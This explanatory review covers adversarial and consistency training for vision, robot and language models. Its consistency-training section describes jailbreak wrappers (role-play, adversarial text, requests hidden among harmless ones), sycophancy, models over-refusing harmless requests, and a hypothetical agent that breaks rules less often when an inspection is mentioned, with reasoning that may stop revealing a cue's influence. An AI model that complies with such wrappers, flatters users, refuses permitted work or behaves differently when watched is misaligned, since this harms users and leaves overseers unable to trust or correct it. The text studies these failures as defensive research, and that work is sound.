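$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, f_θ the model and L the cross-entropy loss. The alteration δ has one entry for each colour value, and the condition under the maximum limits the size of each entry to ε. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the trainer chooses θ to minimize the loss that results. When ε is zero, the formula is the vanilla objective.

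Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). This repeats one small move:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

The settings of Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, are typical, with ε = 4/255, a step size α of 1/255 and ten search steps. One training step then goes as follows:

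1. The program takes a batch of images with no alteration, or a small random one.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. It moves every value one unit in that direction and cuts back any total change larger than four units.
4. It repeats the second and third steps ten times.
5. It computes the loss on the altered images and updates the model's parameters to reduce it, exactly as in vanilla training.

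A colour value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. The next time the same image comes up, the parameters have changed, so the search starts again.

A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. TGA-ZSR, one of the methods that Songlong Xing and colleagues tested, kept 37.9% accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack but only 0.07% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore the better figure to compare, and "robust accuracy" below refers to it unless another attack is named.

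### Why unlimited data can leave a model fragile

Suppose every image belongs to class +1 or −1 and has two features. The large feature equals the class in 90% of images and has the opposite sign in the rest. The tiny feature is always 0.1 times the class. An attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2, which is enough to reverse the sign of the tiny feature but not the large one.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Ordinary loss | Accuracy under attack | Worst-case loss |
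|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the tiny feature, 99.9% confident | 100% | 0.001 | 0% | 6.9 |
| Uses the large feature, 90% confident | 90% | 0.325 | 90% | 0.325 |

Vanilla training selects the first classifier because the tiny feature is always correct on unaltered images. As with a shortcut, adding more images of the same kind changes neither loss. Adversarial training selects the second classifier, even though its clean accuracy is 10 points lower.

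Wider coverage of natural images, which can correct a shortcut, won't help here, because no natural photograph contradicts the tiny feature.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) formalizes this argument, using many weak features instead of a single tiny one. The formal version also explains why training on random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training. If a classifier adds up 10,000 weak features with equal weight, an attacker who shifts each one by ε in the harmful direction moves the total by 10,000ε. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 100ε.

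### How many examples robust accuracy requires

The robust objective often needs more data than the vanilla one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple case. In its model, each example is a point in d dimensions, and the two classes cluster around a vector θ* and its opposite. Each coordinate of θ* can be taken to have size 1, and the noise grows in proportion to the fourth root of d.

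A learner can estimate θ* by averaging n labelled examples, after reversing the sign of those from class −1. With 10,000 dimensions, noise of standard deviation 5 and an attacker who can move each coordinate by 0.5, the approximate accuracies are:

| Labelled examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | about 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

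One example is enough for clean accuracy because the errors in 10,000 estimated coordinates mostly cancel when the classifier adds them up. The attacker doesn't let them cancel. Every coordinate with a wrong estimate is another place to push. Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning algorithm can avoid the problem in this model, because robust accuracy requires, up to a constant, at least

$$n \approx \frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

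examples. A single example still suffices for good clean accuracy, provided the noise is small enough relative to the fourth root of d.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues then showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most of the extra examples don't need human labels. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to label a much larger unlabelled set, and trained a new model on both sets with a robust loss. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, this closes the gap between the two sample sizes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, adding 500,000 unlabelled images improved on the best previous robust accuracy by more than 5 points. In a two-by-two comparison, this is an interaction. The added images helped because the loss was robust, and the tiny-feature example gives no reason to expect the same gain from vanilla training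 on them.

Researchers have since replaced collected images with generated ones. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained networks of increasing size on large generated versions of CIFAR-10. Robustness rose with model size and the amount of data, but the fitted trend levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too. Better generated images made adversarial training more efficient, while poor ones limited the gains from scaling.

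Measured results are still well below that ceiling. RobustBench is a public leaderboard of adversarially trained models, and its newest entries date from 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's most robust model on CIFAR-10 scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% under attacks with changes of up to eight units.

### Ten times the data or ten times the model

Zimmerli and colleagues also asked what scale achieves without adversarial training. They took 36 existing vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and measured attack success rate, which here is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after alteration. With x as the number of training images and m as the number of parameters, they fitted two separate lines to the results:

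$$\mathrm{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\log_{10}x \qquad\quad \mathrm{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\log_{10}m$$

Ten times the data is therefore associated with a success rate about 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times the model size with a rate about 13.4 points lower. The study's summary gives these differences with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. The line for data predicts a success rate of 36.3% for a model trained on 1.2 million images and 33.2% for one trained on 12 million, a relative reduction of about 9%.

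Larger models tend to have larger training sets, and the correlation in this sample was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of ten times the data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of model size was still 12.53 points. With only 36 models, the two effects can't be separated precisely, but most of the apparent benefit of more data seems to come from model size.

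The word "attack" is used loosely here, because none of these attacks used the model's gradients to search for the most harmful change. Two of the six categories overlay geometric masks similar to those in CAPTCHAs. The others are random changes of colour and brightness, manipulated objects, standard corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions. The results mostly measure robustness to visible distortion and natural shift. They provide little evidence about the perturbations in the min-max formula, and CLIP's 0.05% is a reason not to assume that they carry over.

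Much else differed between the models besides size:

- Their architectures, training objectives and methods of selecting images varied together.
- Some models classified images by matching captions, some had a classification layer fitted on top of a frozen network, and others had full supervised training.
- DINOv2-G had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected images. The best SigLIP models had about 155 times as many and nearly matched it.
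- Swinv2-L did well with only 14 million images, at 16.8%.

Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data selection can matter more than data quantity. That's plausible, but DINOv2 also differs from the other models in its objective and architecture, so the comparison doesn't show that selection made the difference. They are also inconsistent about objectives, listing them among the decisive factors in the summary but writing in the conclusion that the type of training had a limited effect. Within a single CLIP architecture, where fewer things vary, models trained on more data were almost always more robust.

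A small experiment in the same study does control the starting model. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet with masks drawn over half the images. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but the masks don't depend on the model's parameters, so by the distinction used for random noise it is a change of data. The fine-tuned networks handled new mask shapes, sizes and rotations but failed on new colours. As with paraphrases for robot policies, the benefit extended only partly beyond the kind of variation added.

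### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

Training a large vision-language model adversarially from scratch would take a lot of compute, so researchers fine-tune CLIP's image encoder instead and leave the text encoder unchanged. They usually aim for zero-shot robustness, meaning robustness on datasets not used in fine-tuning.

TeCoA, the earliest of these methods, applies the min-max formula directly. It turns ImageNet's class names into captions, alters each image to make the correct caption lose to the others, and trains the encoder to choose the correct caption anyway. FARE does without labels. It alters an image so that the encoder's output moves as far as possible from what the original CLIP produced for the clean image, and trains the encoder to stay close to that output:

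$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_{\text{original}}(x)\big\|_2^2\right]$$

FARE is therefore designed to preserve everything the original encoder represented, whereas TeCoA preserves what helps separate 1,000 classes. In Songlong Xing and colleagues' tests, which allowed changes of one unit, FARE kept 59.5% clean accuracy across the 14 datasets and reached 21.0% robust accuracy. TeCoA reached 32.2% robust accuracy but kept only 51.4% clean accuracy. Waseda and colleagues, who used a different CLIP model and allowed four units, found FARE slightly ahead on robust accuracy, 22.4% to 21.8%, so the ranking evidently depends on the setting.

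### What the AdvFLYP controls separate

Goyal and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP with its own pretraining loss improved accuracy on natural shifts. AdvFLYP, a method from Songlong Xing and colleagues, applies this idea to adversarial fine-tuning. It trains on one million image-text pairs from the web instead of ImageNet, and uses CLIP's contrastive loss instead of cross-entropy. The full version adds two penalties, one on the model's matching probabilities and one on the encoder's output vectors. Both keep the values for an altered image close to those for the clean image and to those of the original CLIP.

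Compared with TeCoA, this changes the images, texts, loss and penalties at once, but the study includes enough intermediate runs to attribute much of the difference to individual changes. The table gives average robust accuracy on the 14 datasets.

| Images | Text | Loss | Penalties | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class labels | Cross-entropy | None (TeCoA) | 32.2% |
| ImageNet | Class labels | Contrastive | None | 31.2% |
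| ImageNet | Class labels | Cross-entropy | Probabilities | 33.9% |
| ImageNet | Class labels | Contrastive | Probabilities | 33.3% |
| ImageNet | Class labels | Cross-entropy | Both | 33.9% |
| ImageNet | Generated captions | Contrastive | Both | 36.9% |
| Web | Web text | Contrastive | None (AdvFLYP) | 34.9% |
| Web | Web text | Contrastive | Both (full AdvFLYP) | 37.7% |

The contrastive loss did not help by itself. With the same images and labels, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points without a penalty and by 0.6 with one. Class labels suit this loss badly because a batch of 256 ImageNet images contains about 33 pairs from the same class, and for each pair the loss trains the model to treat a correct caption as wrong.

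Replacing the labels with captions written by another vision-language model, and training with contrastive loss, gave a gain of 3.1 points over cross-entropy with both penalties. This comparison changes the text as well as the loss. Training on captions with ordinary cross-entropy would help separate the two effects, but it would be hard to do because a caption that belongs to only one image can't serve as a class. Since contrastive loss gave no gain with labels, the improvement should come from the captions, or from the combination of captions and contrastive loss.

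Moving from captioned ImageNet to web data then added only 0.8 points. Each training set helped most on images like its own. On ImageNet, the web-trained model was less robust, at 29.5%, compared with 34.3% for the captioned version and 37.2% for labels with one penalty.

The penalties are the best evidence here that adding an objective helps. On the same web pairs, they raised robust accuracy from 34.9% to 37.7% and clean accuracy from 54.3% to 55.8%. The amount of data mattered more. With both penalties, going from 100,000 web pairs to one million raised robust accuracy from 31.8% to 37.7%. Training ran until robustness on a small test set stopped improving, so the model trained on the larger set may also have had more updates.

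All the models in the table were trained on adversarial images. Songlong Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 clean web pairs and, separately, on 100,000 clean ImageNet images, but they report only the clean accuracy of those models, 62.1% and 60.5%. The missing robust accuracy would provide the data-matched vanilla baseline. It would probably be close to zero, since the original CLIP had a robust accuracy of 0.05% after training on 400 million pairs of the same general kind.

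### Better captions for the same images

Waseda and colleagues had tested captions a year earlier with a method called QT-AFT, which adds a contrastive caption term to FARE's loss. They used the same ImageNet images in every run and allowed changes of four units. FARE alone had an average robust accuracy of 22.4% on 16 datasets. Adding class labels raised it to 23.3%, and adding captions instead raised it to 25.8%. Clean accuracy was 50.3% for FARE alone, 49.7% with labels and 51.6% with captions. The losses differ slightly, since the version with labels uses TeCoA's cross-entropy. Like the AdvFLYP controls, these results suggest that richer text helps adversarial fine-tuning.

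Further runs changed only the wording of the captions. Shuffling the words lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points, and removing adjectives and adverbs lowered it by 1.5. Waseda and colleagues conclude from this that descriptive words matter. But training with only the nouns, which also removes adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%, almost as high as with the full captions. With 1,000 test images per dataset, differences of this size may be partly noise.

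The advantage is less clear for a larger CLIP model, where QT-AFT averages 24.7%, TeCoA 25.0% and FARE 25.5%. That order depends on one dataset of tissue slides with two classes. FARE scores 48.0% on it both with and without an attack, which could happen if the model gave every slide the same answer. Without this dataset, QT-AFT averages 24.3% and FARE 23.5%.

The main comparisons in this study are all between adversarially fine-tuned models, so they show which adversarial recipe is better but not how much adversarial training itself contributes. A vanilla baseline, with the same encoder fine-tuned on unaltered versions of the same captioned images, would help measure that contribution.

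### Robot policies

A robot policy can fail because of small errors in its movements as well as in its camera images. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *RobustVLA* that π0's success rate on LIBERO fell to 52.4% when they added noise to its actions equal to 2.5% of the permitted range, and to zero at 5%. Their method adds two terms to the policy's imitation loss. The first uses PGD to search for the small change to the demonstrated action that the policy fits worst, and trains the policy on the changed action too. The second alters the camera images or the instruction but keeps the correct action the same. A selection rule favours whichever kind of alteration currently raises the loss most.

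They tested 17 kinds of disturbance. The table averages their success rates by type.

| Disturbance | Plain π0 | Random input changes | Worst-case actions only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (5 kinds) | 44.5% | 44.3% | 52.8% | 53.3% |
| Camera images (6) | 62.6% | 69.9% | 62.0% | 90.0% |
| Surroundings (3) | 74.8% | 67.2% | 74.9% | 76.9% |
| Instructions (3) | 80.9% | 69.3% | 80.4% | 88.5% |
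| All 17 | 62.6% | 61.8% | 64.8% | 76.6% |

The arm with random input changes is the closest to a vanilla baseline with matching data. It trains on the same kinds of altered input as the full method, but the changes are chosen at random and the worst-case terms are left out. It scored 14.8 points below the full method and slightly below plain π0. The worst-case action term can be judged more directly because it needs no new demonstrations. It added about 8 points under action disturbances and almost nothing elsewhere.

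Plain π0 appears to be the released checkpoint, so the other arms may also have had more training. That alone can't explain the result, since the random arm gained nothing overall. But the random arm may be a weak example of training on wider data. It did worse than plain π0 on reworded instructions, a problem Li and colleagues had almost removed for OpenVLA by training on good paraphrases with the ordinary loss. The full method changes both how severe the alterations are and how training mixes them. When Guo and colleagues removed the selection rule, average success fell from 76.6% to 69.3%.

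The test disturbances are drawn at random from fixed types, so these scores measure robustness to ordinary noise and error, even though training used a worst-case search. Guo and colleagues single out external force as absent from training, which suggests that training covered many of the other disturbances. Success under external force rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

They also varied the number of demonstrations on a real robot arm. For one task, with disturbances at test time, the success rates were:

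| Demonstrations | Plain π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 95.0% |

Each figure comes from about 40 trials, so plain π0's last gain is a difference of two trials. The 30-point gap at 100 demonstrations is much larger, and it shows that more ordinary demonstrations did not substitute for RobustVLA, at least up to 100. It doesn't show that the worst-case loss was necessary, because the comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the altered inputs with the vanilla loss.

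### The cost in clean accuracy

With RobustVLA, success on undisturbed tasks fell only from 96.0% to 95.5%. Adversarially trained image classifiers usually lose more accuracy on clean images, and Bunzel points out that papers seldom report how much. They typically give a robust model's accuracy on clean and attacked images and compare both with earlier robust models. Without results from a model trained without adversarial training, readers can't tell whether a clean accuracy of 84% reflects a loss of 2 points or 10.

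*VanillaBench* adds the missing reference for 186 models from RobustBench. The gaps below are average differences in clean accuracy, in points.

| Dataset and permitted change | Robust models | Best vanilla model | Same or related architecture | Exact same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, eight units per value | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
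| CIFAR-100, eight units per value | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, four units per value | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The second row uses a weaker attack, which limits the combined size of all the changes (the ℓ2 norm). The gap to the best vanilla model exaggerates how much adversarial training hurts performance, because the best vanilla models also have stronger architectures. About half of the architecture comparisons use a related network, since many networks popular in robustness research have no published vanilla score.

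Bunzel gives several reasons why papers leave out the vanilla figure. Researchers in this field measure progress against earlier robust models, and their architectures rarely appear on ordinary leaderboards. Extra data is a further difficulty. On CIFAR-10, 26.5% of the robust models in the eight-unit group trained on additional images, and it isn't obvious whether the vanilla reference should have them too. Some invented figures show how much depends on the answer:

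| | Standard data | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla training | 95% | 97% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 90% |

The robust model trained with extra data scores 5 points below the usual published vanilla score. When both models are trained on the same data, the adversarial objective lowers the score by 7 points with the extra images and by 9 without them. A paper that compares its robust model with the published score therefore understates this drop, because the extra data offsets part of it.

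Bunzel tries to account for this by computing a second set of vanilla references from models without extra data, but the labels he has to rely on are poor. The best ImageNet score in both sets is 91.0%, from CoCa, which was pretrained on billions of images.

ImageNet still gives the most trustworthy estimate of how much accuracy robust models lose, about 8.5 points. Every robust model there is compared with a vanilla model of exactly the same architecture, and 29 of the 30 used no additional data. The vanilla scores come from older training recipes even where newer ones exist, so the true gap could be wider.

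For CLIP, the choice of reference matters less. TeCoA's clean accuracy across the 14 datasets is 10.7 points below the original model's. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean ImageNet images alone lowered it by 1.6 points, so most of TeCoA's loss probably comes from the adversarial training.

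## Consistency training against irrelevant cues and rewordings

Adversarial training requires a search for the most harmful change to each input, but language models often fail under changes that take no search to find. A model that can add 2 and 2 may answer 5 if the user says they like that option, a failure that researchers call sycophancy. A model that refuses a direct request for bomb-making instructions may give them when the user asks for realistic fiction. In both cases, the model responds well to the plain prompt, and the developer knows which added cue should make no difference. Consistency training pairs the plain, or "clean", prompt with a "wrapped" version that contains the cue, and trains the model to respond to both in the same way.

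### Three losses for paired prompts

Let x be the clean prompt, x̃ the wrapped prompt and θ₀ the model's parameters before training. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare two ways of using such pairs. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a method from Chua and colleagues, the original model first answers the clean prompt. Training then raises the probability of that answer, y, after the wrapped prompt:

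$$L_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde{x},\,y_{<t}),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)$$

BCT uses the same loss as vanilla SFT and differs only in its data. Its prompts contain a cue, and the model itself wrote the target answers. BCT therefore counts as a change of data, like adding paraphrases.

It is also a consistency objective, though. Averaged over all the answers that the original model might give to the clean prompt, the loss is:

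$$\mathbb{E}_y[L_{\text{BCT}}] = H\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term is the entropy of the original model's answers, which training can't change. Training can therefore lower only the second term, which measures how far the new model's answers to the wrapped prompt diverge from the original model's answers to the clean one. With one sampled answer per prompt, BCT is a noisy way of minimising that divergence.

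Activation consistency training (ACT), the other method, compares the model's internal state instead of its answers. It uses the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the network reads and adds to at every token. If h is this vector at token t and layer l, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\|^2\right]$$

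The average covers only the tokens that both prompts end with, and ACT never trains on a response. If the wrapped prompt puts "A math expert usually answers (B)" in front of a question, the shared tokens are the question itself. If a jailbreak adds text after the request, there may be little left to match except the marker that ends the prompt.

Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching activations could help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on prompts containing a wrong suggestion and overwrote its activations with those from the same prompts without it. The model then avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single middle layer raised the figure only to 65%, so they applied ACT to every layer.

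A third option adds a divergence penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\big)$$

Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 after the clean prompt and 0.6 after the wrapped prompt. The divergence is then about 0.23 nats. Training can bring it to zero by raising 0.6 to 0.9, lowering 0.9 to 0.6, or moving both to 0.1, so the SFT term has to supply the information about which answer is right. BCT and ACT have no such term, but they keep the clean side fixed at the original model's behaviour.

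### Sycophancy and the author of the targets

Irpan and colleagues tested these methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, all Google models from 2024 and 2025. They turned off Gemini's reasoning before answering and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The training pairs came from three collections of multiple-choice questions. In each wrapped version, the user says they prefer a wrong answer.

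Both baselines use the same question set. One is DPO, a form of preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the model's answer to the clean prompt relative to its answer to the wrapped one. The other is vanilla SFT on the wrapped prompts, with answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, wrote for Chua and colleagues. In the table, the first figure is how often a model avoided the user's wrong suggestion on MMLU questions, and the second is its accuracy on the unmodified questions.

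| Model | Untouched | SFT on old answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.8% / 52.8% | 72.0% / 60.9% | 64.0% / 58.6% | 61.7% / 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 70.3% / 77.3% | 71.9% / 77.2% | 82.4% / 77.7% | 80.0% / 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 64.0% / 65.3% | 66.1% / 65.3% | 73.3% / 66.5% | 74.0% / 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 73.0% / 79.7% | 72.5% / 82.9% | 80.1% / 83.3% | 79.5% / 82.3% |
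| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 81.4% / 66.4% | 73.0% / 89.6% | 86.7% / 87.8% | 89.2% / 89.1% |

SFT on old answers is close to a matched-data control for BCT because both use the same loss and questions and differ mainly in the source of the targets. BCT did better on both measures for every model, except for a tie on sycophancy for Gemma 2 2B. The gap was largest for Gemini, whose ordinary accuracy fell by 24 points after SFT on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers and by about 1 point after BCT.

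Irpan and colleagues call targets stale if they come from an older model that may write worse answers (capability staleness) or follow guidelines the developer has since changed (specification staleness). GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers are stale in both ways, and probably also differ in style, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these made the results worse.

To isolate the effect of the pairing, another control would train on the same self-written answers but show the model the clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues don't report such a run, although theory suggests that it would change little. At the start of training, the expected gradient on answers sampled from the model itself is zero:

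$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

The control would still help check the side effects. Several models got slightly better at ordinary MMLU questions after BCT or ACT, and Irpan and colleagues suggest that training may simply have prepared the models for multiple-choice questions.

DPO, which adds the model's bad answer to the data, gave the largest improvement for the smallest model but made Gemini 13 points more sycophantic than before. ACT and BCT had similar scores but seem to work differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the activations for the two prompts moved further apart, and training with ACT barely reduced the BCT loss.

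### Jailbreaks and unnecessary refusals

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in role-play, added adversarial text before or after them, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs where the model refused the clean request and complied with the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The old answers now came from the previous generation of the same family, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

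The table shows the attack success rate, then the share of harmless requests the model answered, each averaged over two test sets. The harmless requests are designed to resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Untouched | SFT on old answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% / 93.8% | 11.3% / 82.8% | 22.2% / 88.7% | 57.8% / 94.8% | 27.0% / 89.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% / 95.1% | 11.8% / 76.6% | 9.9% / 81.1% | 47.5% / 97.1% | 14.7% / 91.2% |
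| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% / 93.8% | 12.6% / 85.1% | 5.8% / 73.8% | 38.1% / 88.3% | 5.7% / 75.5% |

These results don't support the staleness explanation. Both Gemma 3 models resisted more attacks after SFT on old answers than after BCT, though they also refused more harmless requests. The reverse was true for Gemini. Models trained on old answers scored 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on MMLU, but this is close to the measurement error. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the previous generation may not have been outdated enough to do harm. If so, the problem in the sycophancy experiment was that the teacher was weak, and a competent teacher of any age might have done as well as the model itself.

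BCT probably makes models refuse harmless requests because the filter leaves only refusals as training targets, so a model that refused everything would fit the data perfectly. Gemini didn't learn to refuse everything, since its attack success rate fell by about 90% in relative terms and its willingness to answer harmless requests by only 20%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with normal answers would fix most of the over-refusal. They left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

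ACT blocked fewer attacks but caused fewer unnecessary refusals, and combining it with BCT gave about the same result as BCT alone. The harmless test sets contain only 191 requests, so small differences in unnecessary refusals mean little. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all the responses. On difficult cases that the researchers labelled themselves, its labels matched theirs 91% of the time for harmful compliance but only 79% for refusals.

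### When the clean response is a bad target

Consistency training teaches a model to behave on altered prompts as it does on the clean prompt, so it can make a model consistently unsafe. Irpan and colleagues point this out and use a filter for this reason. The sycophancy targets have a milder version of the problem. If the model gets the clean question wrong, BCT trains it to repeat its mistake when the user suggests a different answer.

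Training can make behaviour worse. Suppose an AI agent breaks a rule in 30% of ordinary tasks and in 10% of tasks where the prompt mentions an inspection. If a developer treats the inspection as an irrelevant cue and applies BCT without a filter, the 10% rate will rise towards 30%. A filter prevents this only if somebody can recognise the bad responses, which is easier for bomb-making instructions than for subtle reasoning errors.

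A related objection is that BCT makes any remaining influence of the cue harder to detect in a model's written reasoning. The target response comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue. Training on it teaches the model not to write "the user seems to prefer A", whether or not the preference still affects its answer. Irpan and colleagues couldn't check for this because they ran Gemini without its reasoning.

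Matching answer rates instead of text would reduce the problem. The model would respond to both prompts many times, and the loss would compare only how often its responses end in each answer, so the reasoning could still mention the cue. ACT also doesn't directly train the wording of a response. After ACT, Gemini more often played along with a role-play jailbreak while withholding the harmful information, whereas after BCT it tended to give a standard refusal.

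### Irrelevant text and images in vision-language models

A vision-language model can also fail because of an input that it doesn't need. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify photographs and added a sentence that linked the image to a wrong option. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 95.3% to 43.5%. They also attached unrelated photographs to text-only questions, which lowered accuracy less.

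They then fine-tuned the models in stages. The first version used ordinary questions about images. The second added image classification and text-only questions, and copies of the examples with irrelevant text or images added. The third kept this mixture and added a KL penalty on differences between the predictions for each original and its altered copy. The table shows accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, a small set of photographs, when the inputs include misleading text.

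| Model | Untouched | Ordinary questions | Mixed and altered data | Same data with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.3% | 96.0% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.5% | 41.5% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73.0% | 72.0% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 13.6% | 16.3% | 38.2% | 98.3% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 50.9% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 98.7% |

More of the usual training data didn't help, and it made InstructBLIP-13B much worse. The mixed data solved the problem for LLaVA with the ordinary loss, and the penalty then added less than a point. For InstructBLIP, the penalty produced most of the gain, 60 points for the smaller model and 89 for the larger. The last two columns use the same examples and nearly the same training time, so the difference between them is good evidence that the loss mattered.

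It isn't clear why InstructBLIP needed the penalty. The mixed data already contained misleading sentences with the correct answer as the target, so the vanilla loss should have taught the model to ignore them. A failure of optimisation seems more likely than a lack of information in the data. Adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the input, with no consistency penalty, raised accuracy to 72.5% for the smaller InstructBLIP model and 87.0% for the larger, so much of the improvement was possible without comparing the two predictions.

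Moving from ordinary questions to mixed data adds altered copies, but it also adds new tasks, with training examples from the datasets used in the tests. A run with the new tasks but no altered copies would separate their effects. The new tasks clearly had some effect of their own, since LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose from 61.3% to 78.6% with an uninformative image.

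Cai and colleagues tested transfer on new kinds of distraction and on two datasets absent from training, Food-101 (photographs of food) and ARC-Challenge (science questions). They also trained versions with adversarial noise, using a search similar to PGD to add it to the representation of the irrelevant text or image.

| Test and model | Untouched | Mixed and altered data | With adversarial noise | With noise and consistency penalty |
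|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 with scanned text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.7% | 96.5% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| Food-101 with scanned text, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6% | 83.5% | 86.7% | 89.5% |
| Food-101 with scanned text, InstructBLIP-7B | 48.0% | 56.5% | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| ARC-Challenge with a screenshot, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.6% | 80.2% | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| ARC-Challenge with a screenshot, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% | 62.6% |
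| ARC-Challenge with a screenshot, InstructBLIP-7B | 36.5% | 30.7% | 44.5% | 57.0% |

The altered data had worked very well for LLaVA on familiar tasks but gave it little or no benefit here. The added objectives helped all three models, though some of the gain is in general accuracy rather than robustness. Adding the penalty raised LLaVA's ARC-Challenge score by 5.2 points with a screenshot and by 4.9 points with an image of random pixels, the baseline for text-only questions.

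The method also requires someone to identify correctly which input is irrelevant. In its full form, it applies adversarial noise only to the input the task doesn't need, either the image or the text. When Cai and colleagues applied noise to both inputs on every task, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ordinary questions about images fell from 66.8% to 61.5%, below the original model's 63.8%.

### Equivalent questions about the same image

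The answer to one question about an image can limit what the answer to another should be. For example, if a batter has just hit a ball, the ball should be flying away from the batter. In *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built ConVBench, a benchmark of 686 images with two such related questions for each image. They call a model consistent on a pair if it gets both questions right or both wrong, and they also report how often it gets both right.

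For training, they had GPT-4.1 write question pairs and answers for 5,000 other photographs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on these with standard SFT and, separately, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question (here eight) and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer gets 1 point for being correct and 0.5 for being consistent with an answer to the paired question, so a wrong answer gets half a point if the paired answer is wrong too.

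| Training | ConVBench, consistent | ConVBench, both right | V*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 33.2% | 64.4% |
| Vanilla SFT | 72.6% | 67.0% | 57.7% |
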